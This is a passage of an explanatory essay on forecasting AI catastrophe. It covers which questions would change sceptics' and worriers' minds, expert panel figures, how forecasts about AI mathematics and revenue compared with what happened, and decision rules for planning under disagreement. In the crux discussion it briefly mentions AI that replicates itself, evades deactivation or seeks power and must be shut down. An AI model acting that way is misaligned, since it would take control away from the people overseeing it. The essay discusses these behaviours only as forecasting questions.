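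The researchers used a logarithmic measure, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. If p is the current forecast, c the chance that the event happens, and p₁ and p₀ the forecasts after a yes and a no, it works out as

VOI = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With logarithms to base 10, Alice's question is worth 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so her question is worth about 2% as much. That is about as good as the concerned group's highest-ranked questions. When the researchers instead took each person's own best question, the median value was 5.3% of an oracle's for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

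Sceptics whose forecasts are consistent must also think they are unlikely to raise them sharply. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't think they have more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their forecast to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together, so the researchers separately measured how much each answer would narrow the gap. The best question for this was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

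| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If a yes has a 22% chance, a compromise between the two forecasts, the expected gap shrinks by one point, to about 21.7 points. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, answering the question would close 5.35% of the disagreement. Most of the convergence would come from a no, which would reassure Yael, while a yes would push the two further apart.

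The expected convergence also depends on whose probability is used. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can consistently expect evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction. With Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9 points, so Blake expects Yael's forecast to move closer to Blake's.

The 5% figure is for one question. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, which could move them much further. People also don't reliably know how they would respond. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes imagining two AI disasters with a rising death toll before 2030, their median forecast of existential catastrophe was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, which was lower than their forecast if no such disasters occurred.

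### What would change each side's mind

Each group said it would learn most from its own peers. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. The concerned group's most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of existential risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's would not change. Participants presumably assumed that people whose judgement they trusted would change their minds only if there was good evidence.

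The groups' other top questions hardly overlapped. The sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would advance, whether AI would sway an election on its own initiative, and whether a developer would have to shut down an expensive system for seeking power. They gave little weight to theory, but demonstrations would change their forecasts. If evaluators found the abilities in the METR question, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. The concerned group cared more about war between major powers and about a theoretical solution to alignment. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance by 2030. Finding one would cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

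Answers to many of the questions people usually argue about would do little to change the forecasts. Learning whether AI could write popular apps and publishable review articles by itself would not change the median forecast in either group. Both already expected powerful AI this century, so evidence of growing ability did little to change their views on whether it would be dangerous. Participants also considered whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, and it has since solved famous open ones. The median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's median was 20% if it did and 24% if it didn't.

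Economic growth was a poor crux for another reason. Participants didn't think that American growth averaging 4% up to 2030 would be very surprising, and many saw no clear link between growth and risk. They disagreed more about the probability that the world economy would grow by over 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Explosive growth would show that AI was very powerful, but also that people had controlled it well enough to put it to work. So even a clear answer about AI's effect on the economy might not narrow this dispute.

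### What the expert panel expected in 2026

A broader group of experts gave more recent forecasts in LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how likely they thought AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put it at 1%, 5% and 10%.

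The XPT used the same death toll but did not assume any particular rate of AI progress. Its AI experts gave a probability of 12%, higher than even LEAP's rapid-progress figure, while its superforecasters gave 2.13%, close to LEAP's slow-progress figure. LEAP's experts are therefore probably less alarmed than the XPT's were, despite four more years of AI progress, though the difference may only reflect who took part.

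The median expert's forecast for 2100 changes fivefold depending on the pace of progress. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration differed by much more, a factor of well over 100, though on a stricter definition of catastrophe. Learning how fast AI will improve would therefore probably leave much of their dispute unresolved. LEAP's panellists mostly agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

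Experts and superforecasters agree much more about those smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third by then. They most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The high chance of such an event is one of the more useful shared claims for a planner, because the people usually most sceptical about extinction are at least as worried as the experts about these smaller disasters.

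One survey can sound far more alarming than another because it sets a lower threshold for catastrophe. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. A $100 billion loss would be serious, but far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

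LEAP's experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as such a restriction, because the models were already public. But the suspension shows that a government was willing to act against a leading model, and many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction had been relying on governments to do so.

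### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about more than AI. The sceptics start by observing that the world usually changes slowly. They argue that predictions of sudden transformation have a poor record, that new technologies spread more slowly than enthusiasts expect, and that people respond to dangers as they appear. They also think killing everyone would be very difficult, since millions live in remote places. They therefore consider extinction within a few decades an extraordinary claim that thought experiments are not enough to support.

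The sceptics argue from the past, which may be a poor guide to something without precedent. Big changes sometimes come quickly, and people have never lived alongside anything more intelligent than themselves, so history cannot show how often they would survive it. The sceptics' argument is also a better reason to think a catastrophe is far off than to think it will never happen, as their own forecasts for later centuries suggest.

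The concerned group points out that after humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents, often without anyone intending it. The group argues that an AI far more capable than people might similarly destroy humanity while pursuing some other goal, because it needed the same resources or treated people as a threat.

But most species have survived humans. One sceptic pointed out that nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach. People also design AI, train it largely on human writing, and can test it before they use it, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted. The concerned participants reply that training may produce goals its designers did not intend. The comparison shows how a catastrophe could happen without malice, but nobody can use it to estimate a probability without knowing how often training produces such goals.

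Both groups doubt outcomes that require a long chain of events, but they disagree about which outcome requires one. If four independent things must all happen and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. A sceptic who thinks extinction needs four such things to go wrong therefore puts the chance of extinction at about 6%, while a concerned participant who thinks survival needs four things to go right puts it at about 94%. The estimate depends on which outcome they treat as the default. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a developer careless enough to make one mistake is more likely to make the next.

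Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group relies on multi-step arguments because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another agreed but replied that such arguments usually fail, and that it should count heavily against them that they didn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records. This is a fair reason to doubt the highest estimates but a weaker reason to accept 0.12%, since those records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years.

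Some sceptics thought the difference mattered less for policy than it appeared. One called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. This holds for precautions cheap enough to justify at either figure, but the difference matters a great deal for expensive ones. A measure that cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth would lower it by 2 percentage points on the concerned group's final median, but by only 0.012 points on the sceptics'. If both groups valued survival equally, the concerned group could justify paying more than 160 times as much for the measure.

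## How the shared claims have fared against events

Forecasting records come mostly from questions that resolve within a couple of years, and for now only those questions can test whether forecasters tend to be right when they agree about AI. Enough have resolved since 2025 for a first assessment. Forecasters of nearly every kind underestimated how well AI would do in mathematics and how much revenue the companies that sell it would earn. They were more accurate about the wider economy, where they expected little change.

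Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, made the broadest comparison of forecasts with events in October 2026. He found that AI experts had been too cautious, though less so than superforecasters and the public, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who allowed 6 to 18 months for what those leaders expected within six months would have done well. Some of Todd's comparisons are less clear-cut when checked against the original forecasts.

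| Question | Shared forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 (LEAP experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (ESPAI researchers) | September 2026 |
| AI wins gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance (XPT experts), 2.3% (XPT superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
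| Share of work that AI assists at the end of 2025 | 4% (most LEAP panellists) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

### The surprise in mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that take a specialist hours or, for the hardest, days. The best AI had solved 19% of them when LEAP's panellists made their forecasts in mid-2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median member of the public expected AI to solve 50% by the end of 2030, and that only 23% of the experts expected it to solve 90% or more. Todd had made a bolder forecast than most, 32% by the end of 2026, but AI passed that before the end of 2025.

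The test changed in the meantime. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 in which Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In the main set of 300, it corrected 123 and removed 5. An AI that solves a problem correctly still loses the point if the official answer is wrong. If all 128 faulty problems had been unanswerable, no AI could have scored above 57% on the old version, and the experts' 75% would have been impossible. Some of the errors may have been harmless, so the real ceiling was probably higher, but part of the rise from about 40% to 94% may still come from the corrections. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason to be cautious about its own models' scores.

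Even so, the forecast was too low. The experts were estimating how much of this mathematics AI could do, and they expected it to still miss a quarter in 2030. AI has since also solved the 43 hardest problems, which Epoch AI keeps in a separate set. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in September, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last of them. By then, every problem had been solved at least once by some AI. The two camps' joint statement sets a stricter standard, which requires a single system to outscore the best humans.

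Todd blames part of his error on misreading scores. He had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 10% to 20% would have been a closer match. One way to correct for this is to use odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed. The best FrontierMath score was 24% after OpenAI's o3 model appeared at the end of 2024, and 40.7% a year later, so the odds rose from 0.32 to 0.69. Multiplying the odds by the same factor each year gives 60% at the end of 2026 and 76% at the end of 2027. Starting from the 2% that AI had scored before o3 gives 96% at the end of 2026. The projection depends heavily on the starting point, but both versions reach the experts' figure for 2030 at least three years early. The experts could not have known the 40.7% score, but they must have expected progress to slow down.

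The researchers in the 2024 ESPAI survey were further off. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents resolved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. By December, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, by Braverman, also listed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader form of another of them, among the problems AI had solved. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something like this in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

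LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance was the same each year for 15 years, that works out to about 6% a year. The event came roughly a year later, which was unlikely on their view, but events with those odds are not rare. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and on problems that need a new idea, and many of the people who underestimated AI here probably expected the same.

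### The same mistake in 2022

Participants in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI in much the same way. In September 2025 the tournament's organizers reported on the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

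| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results from the tournament are closer to one large surprise about AI than to four separate ones, because improvement in the same kind of language model produced them all. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, which would be a disastrous record, but that calculation is valid only for unrelated events.

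The participants were too optimistic about clean energy, so they had not underestimated technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, a small fraction of what either group had forecast.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, however, neither experts nor superforecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

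Forecasters' accuracy on these short-range questions also had no clear relationship with how worried they were about existential risk, so the record so far is no reason to prefer either the sceptics' 0.12% or the concerned group's 20%. A question that resolves in 2030 may be more informative. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

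### Where forecasters came closer

Two of Todd's examples of underestimation are weaker than they look. He writes that most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. But the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting those forecasts when METR published its result for Mythos. That result passed the public's median forecast but fell slightly short of the medians for experts and superforecasters. Around the time the experts finished answering, AI had already made 84% of the gain they expected over the rest of the year. They were very probably too cautious, but this result alone did not prove it.

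His other example is the share of work that AI assists. Most panellists expected it to be 4% at the end of 2025, but it was 5.7%. They underestimated it because they had been given an outdated starting figure of 2%. The revised starting figure is 4.1%. If that is comparable with the 5.7%, the share grew by about 40%, less than the doubling the panellists had expected.

People who follow AI closely predicted a single year of its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom came to the survey through an AI newsletter or its social media posts. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering (1.1, against 1.13). They were too low for a test of hacking (62%, against 82%) and one of simple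 computer use (60%, against 72.6%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs (88%, against 80.9%). Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and they did about as well as those who expected this later.

The same people badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but starting from the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion even at the upper end of the growth rates that many of them cited. *AI 2027* was also too low. Its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, by which time Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Revenue is the best evidence against the idea that AI does well on tests but isn't useful,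 though it doesn't measure how much customers gain.

Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also overestimated its pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Todd estimates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as their scenario projected, and their own later estimate was about 75%.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Investment in data centres has added a few tenths of a percent to American GDP, and the fall in white-collar employment has several possible causes. The forecasters were right, but this was easy to predict, because the rule that assumes no change would have given the same answer. Public concern about AI rose less than expected. The 421 forecasters thought 2% of Americans would name computers or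 advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus showed the same mixture. An analyst writing for Open Philanthropy found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Forecasts in the 2016 ESPAI survey, made before the tournament, did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the survey's 32 milestones after ChatGPT had appeared and judged that researchers' overall expectations had been "just right".

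### The written agreements a year later

The five signatories of the November 2025 statement said that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate within a few years. They were right, and it happened before the few years were up. Only months before the statement, fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts expected one of the hardest benchmarks to saturate even by 2030. The signatories' claim was vaguer, and they had seen a few more months of progress, but on this point the opponents who wrote together did better than LEAP's panel of 339.

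They did worse at predicting what AI would be unable to do. They wrote that AI systems in early 2029 "will not be able to independently discover new science", a claim that has already failed in mathematics. The agents that resolved Navier–Stokes were arguably not independent, because mathematicians directed them. But in October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems, with 24 hours for each system and no human help. Thirty expert reviewers graded the answers. The best system solved nine problems, and every problem was solved by at least one system. These problems already had solutions, so the test measured ability rather than discovery. Combined with the year's new theorems, though, the results leave very little of the claim intact for mathematics. It may last longer in sciences that require physical experiments.

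The test also counts against the statement's claim that, before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". The signatories didn't say how many hours they meant, but a system that can work unaided on research problems for up to a day is at least close to the limit they had in mind.

Their claim that research would accelerate before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so", is also in doubt. If METR is right that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, the claim holds only if a doubling is not dramatic. Lifland, his fellow signatory Kokotajlo and their colleagues clearly consider it dramatic, since they have called for a pause in response.

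All five had also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Nothing has refuted this, but the five no longer agree on it. The rapid-progress side's forecasts from November 2026 do not fit it, and Kapoor and Narayanan have not made the same shift. Kokotajlo would have struggled to sign the statement in April 2025 too, when his median for strong AGI was 2028. All five could accept it only because they met when his side's dates were at their latest. A planner who read it in November 2025 might have thought the point was settled, but the two sides' changing forecasts had only briefly overlapped.

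Alignment remains unsolved. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that companies "are not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher. Sceptics and worriers in the 2023 debate had both put the chance of even a theoretical solution by 2030 at 5%. Both groups therefore expected no solution after a year, and the lack of one is only weak evidence that either group judged well.

The claim that AI still fails at simple tasks also holds on the evidence so far, though some of that evidence is getting old. At the end of 2025, the best agents failed more than a quarter of the tasks in the test of simple computer use, which include adding page numbers to a document. Narayanan's measurements, presented in July 2026, showed reliability improving far more slowly than accuracy. In October, reviewers for First Proof found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions, though crediting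 earlier work is much easier for a mathematician than finding the proof. The signatories' own example, booking a flight on an ordinary website, can't be checked until the end of 2029, and they said only that failure then would not surprise them.

### Which kinds of agreement lasted

The floors look best so far. AI assists more work than it did in 2024, and nothing has happened to undermine the comparison with the internet. Claims about limits look worst, but much of this contrast comes from checking the claims in December 2026. By now, a claim that something will happen by 2030 may have come true, but it cannot have failed. The reverse holds for a claim that something will not happen before 2029. The floors would therefore look better now even if both kinds of claim proved equally reliable in the end.

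Questions whose dates have passed give a fairer test, because forecasters could have missed in either direction. The results above include twelve such questions about AI: the four from the 2022 tournament, the five benchmarks from the 2025 survey, that survey's questions on revenue and public concern, and LEAP's on work. Forecasters were too low on eight, too high on two and about right on two. If the ten misses were independent and equally likely to fall either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The misses are not independent, so the evidence of a general bias, already modest, is weaker than this figure suggests. The evidence is strongest for mathematics, where forecasts for several years ahead were badly wrong.

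The other kinds of agreement have hardly been tested. No one has built strong AGI, so the conditional claims about it remain untested. Claims that something is possible have survived because almost nothing could have refuted them. Agreements on what to do are not predictions, so they can be judged only by their results once someone has acted on them.

### Why a hundred forecasters can count as two

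People often treat a large panel as strong evidence because individual mistakes should cancel out. They cancel only if they are different mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. Each error then has a common part, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging N forecasts divides the private variance by N and leaves the common part as it was:

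Var(average error) = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

With 100 forecasters and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.505s². Two forecasters with independent errors would achieve 0.5s², so averaging the hundred is about as accurate as averaging two independent forecasters. Expanding the panel to LEAP's 339 experts would add almost no accuracy. Even at r = 0.1, a hundred forecasters are only about as accurate as nine independent ones.

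Nobody has measured r for forecasts of AI, but the FrontierMath results suggest that it was high on that question. At least three quarters of the experts expected a lower score in 2030 than AI achieved in 2026. If their errors had been independent and scattered around the truth, about half of the forecasts would have been too high. Recruiting from more professions would probably not have helped, because economists, computer scientists and the other experts gave similar answers. Groups can also give different answers without their errors being independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of cases, and on FrontierMath this put the public further from the truth.

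A larger group can even do worse. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap too small to be statistically significant. A team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind. Adding weaker forecasters explains at least part of that, so the result is not an estimate of r, but it shows that a group's size is a poor guide to its accuracy. The contest is also consistent with one of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, although the programs have narrowed the gap from about 20 points in the spring of 2025.

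### Whether opponents make different mistakes

This problem should be smaller when opponents agree. If the rapid-progress camp extends trends in AI and the normal-technology camp reasons from the history of electricity, their errors should be less correlated than those of two hundred people who read the same charts. By the formula, two opponents with wholly independent errors would count for slightly more than the hundred panellists with r = 0.5. If the opponents' errors also had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would count for only one and a third independent forecasters.

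The joint statement's record is mixed. Agreement should be most convincing when one side accepts something awkward for its own view. Kapoor and Narayanan made such a concession when they accepted that benchmarks would soon saturate, and they were right. Their opponents also made one, accepting that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029, but they were wrong and, like everyone else, had underestimated AI progress. One success and one clear failure are too few to show that opponents who agree are more reliable than panels.

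The failure suggests that the two sides' near-term forecasts are less independent than their long-term ones. Narayanan and Kapoor have good grounds for saying that the two worldviews have no easy middle ground, but the worldviews differ mainly over what follows from better AI. When forecasting the next few years, both sides were looking at the same models, which in 2025 had not yet settled a famous open problem. Epoch AI makes a similar point about Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for advanced AI are far apart because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean, not necessarily about how fast the scores will rise. Two such forecasters can agree on next year's scores by extrapolating the same trend. Their methods diverge mainly over the 2030s, and no forecast about that decade has resolved yet.

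## The case for work that pays off in every camp's future

Governments and research funders have to choose projects long before events in the 2030s can settle the dispute between the camps. One proposal is that they start with robust measures, which do acceptably well in every plausible future, whether or not they are the best in any one. Advocates argue that nobody can give well-founded probabilities for the disputed futures, but that some work helps in all of them. They add that people who expect different futures can support this work together, which makes it more likely to happen, and conclude that funders should do it first.

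In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a well-founded probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. Catastrophic AI risk has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. They also don't think policymakers can simply compromise. Letting only a few licensed companies build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which they think makes the risks of a normal technology worse. Releasing models openly would have the opposite effects. They therefore want policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

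Their objection to probabilities is strongest for catastrophes decades away. Forecasts for the next few years do have a track record, though it is poor in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also rates trends in computing power and investment as much more robust signals than any date for AGI. Funders therefore have some information about the probabilities, and a rule that ignores probabilities discards it.

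### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners in other fields have faced the same difficulty. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method from the research organization RAND called robust decision making. A conventional analysis predicts the future and then looks for the best plan. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

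1. The people making the decision set out their goals, options and uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, varying the assumptions.
3. They search the results for combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail.
4. They weigh possible repairs against the cost, and everyone repeats the process until the decision-makers settle on a plan.

In 2007 RAND tested a Southern California water agency's long-range plan, which had not considered climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Costs rose that high only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. People at the agency did not have to agree on how likely that combination was. Keeping the same early steps,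 but checking supply against demand every five years and acting when the gap grew too wide, cut the number of costly futures to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage reduced the number to 25, and the agency chose that plan. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped win over even customers who doubted climate change.

Most of the improvement came from a commitment to monitor and adjust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends something similar for AI. It separates investments that make sense on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, from policies that depend on a date, such as strict safety rules in the near term. It also suggests events that should trigger a rethink, such as AI completing multi-week software projects by itself. But it warns against making the response automatic, because AI has passed several milestones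 that once seemed remarkable, and none changed policy dramatically.

The water agency had a model that could estimate the cost of each plan in each future, and AI planners have no such model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for many AI policies, nobody knows how large the effects would be, or even whether they would help or harm. Anyone who applies the method to AI has to guess how each policy would turn out in each future, and people may dispute those guesses as much as the probabilities.

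### Minimax regret

A simpler rule, minimax regret, needs payoffs but no probabilities. An option's regret in a given future is how much less it achieves there than the best option would have. Under this rule, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes how economists use it for climate policy, where they disagree about how sensitive the climate is and how much damage warming will do.

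Suppose a funder must choose one of three programmes, with these invented payoffs:

| Programme | Payoff if AI is fast | Payoff if AI is slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Bet on a fast future | 10 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Bet on a slow future | 1 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Robust work has the smallest worst regret, so the rule selects it. A funder willing to use a probability may choose differently. If p is the chance of a fast future, robust work is worth 5, the bet on a fast future is worth 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p, and the bet on a slow future is worth p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 6p. Robust work has the highest expected value only if p is between one third and four ninths. Its lead is largest when p is 40%, where each bet is worth 4.6 and robust work is ahead by 0.4.

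People who are confident in either direction would therefore reject the robust work. Someone who gives the fast future a 60% chance expects a payoff of 6.4 from betting on it, and someone who gives it a 10% chance expects 6.4 from betting on the slow one. By their own estimates, each would lose 1.4 by funding the robust work instead. They might still fund it to win the other's cooperation, but the payoffs alone don't justify it for either of them.

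The result also depends on the robust work having a high enough payoff. If its payoff were only 2 in each future, its worst regret would be 8, and the rule would favor the bet on a fast future. Max-min, a more cautious rule, picks the option with the highest worst-case payoff. It would still favor the robust work, because either bet could have a payoff as low as 1. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, max-min is often too conservative.

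Minimax regret can also change its recommendation when someone adds an option that it doesn't recommend. Suppose a riskier bet joins the original three programmes, with a payoff of 13 in a fast future and nothing in a slow one. The worst regret of robust work rises from 5 to 8, while that of the original bet on a fast future stays at 6 and that of the new bet is 7. The rule now selects the original bet over robust work, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. Anyone who can add an ambitious proposal to the list can therefore change the answer, which makes the rule more useful for seeing how badly a choice could turn out than for making the choice.

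### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, suggests looking for actions that hold up across people's ethical views as well as their beliefs about the future. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already described something similar in courts, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Judges have to decide many cases quickly, alongside colleagues whose philosophies they reject, so they often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without settling the deeper question.

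Sunstein's example in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans have duties to other species, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will provide a medicine, but they can all support the same law. People can also agree on a broad principle and disagree about how to apply it. For example, people who all accept that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) observes that people who disagree about an abstraction can often make progress by discussing something more specific. In AI policy, that could mean discussing who may inspect a training run before discussing whether superintelligence is coming.

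Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to an earlier division in AI policy between people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more advanced systems. They recommend such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to be settled soon and the practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support measures against AI-generated disinformation, because a society needs reliable public information to deal with either danger.

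Stix and Maas also argue that a united community has more influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for a treaty in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers argued with one another in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to shape policy. A few selected cases can't show how much unity mattered. The missile treaty, for example, also needed two governments that wanted it.

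They acknowledge three weaknesses in such agreements. People who have not discussed their reasons may not know when their agreement will end. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. And a carelessly written one may contain only a vague principle. A promise to develop AI responsibly commits people to nothing, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests.

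There is some evidence that AI policy can attract broad support. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting between two members of Congress and experts from industry and research institutions. Participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten the economy, national security and global stability, though they considered timelines uncertain and the idea of AGI contested. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

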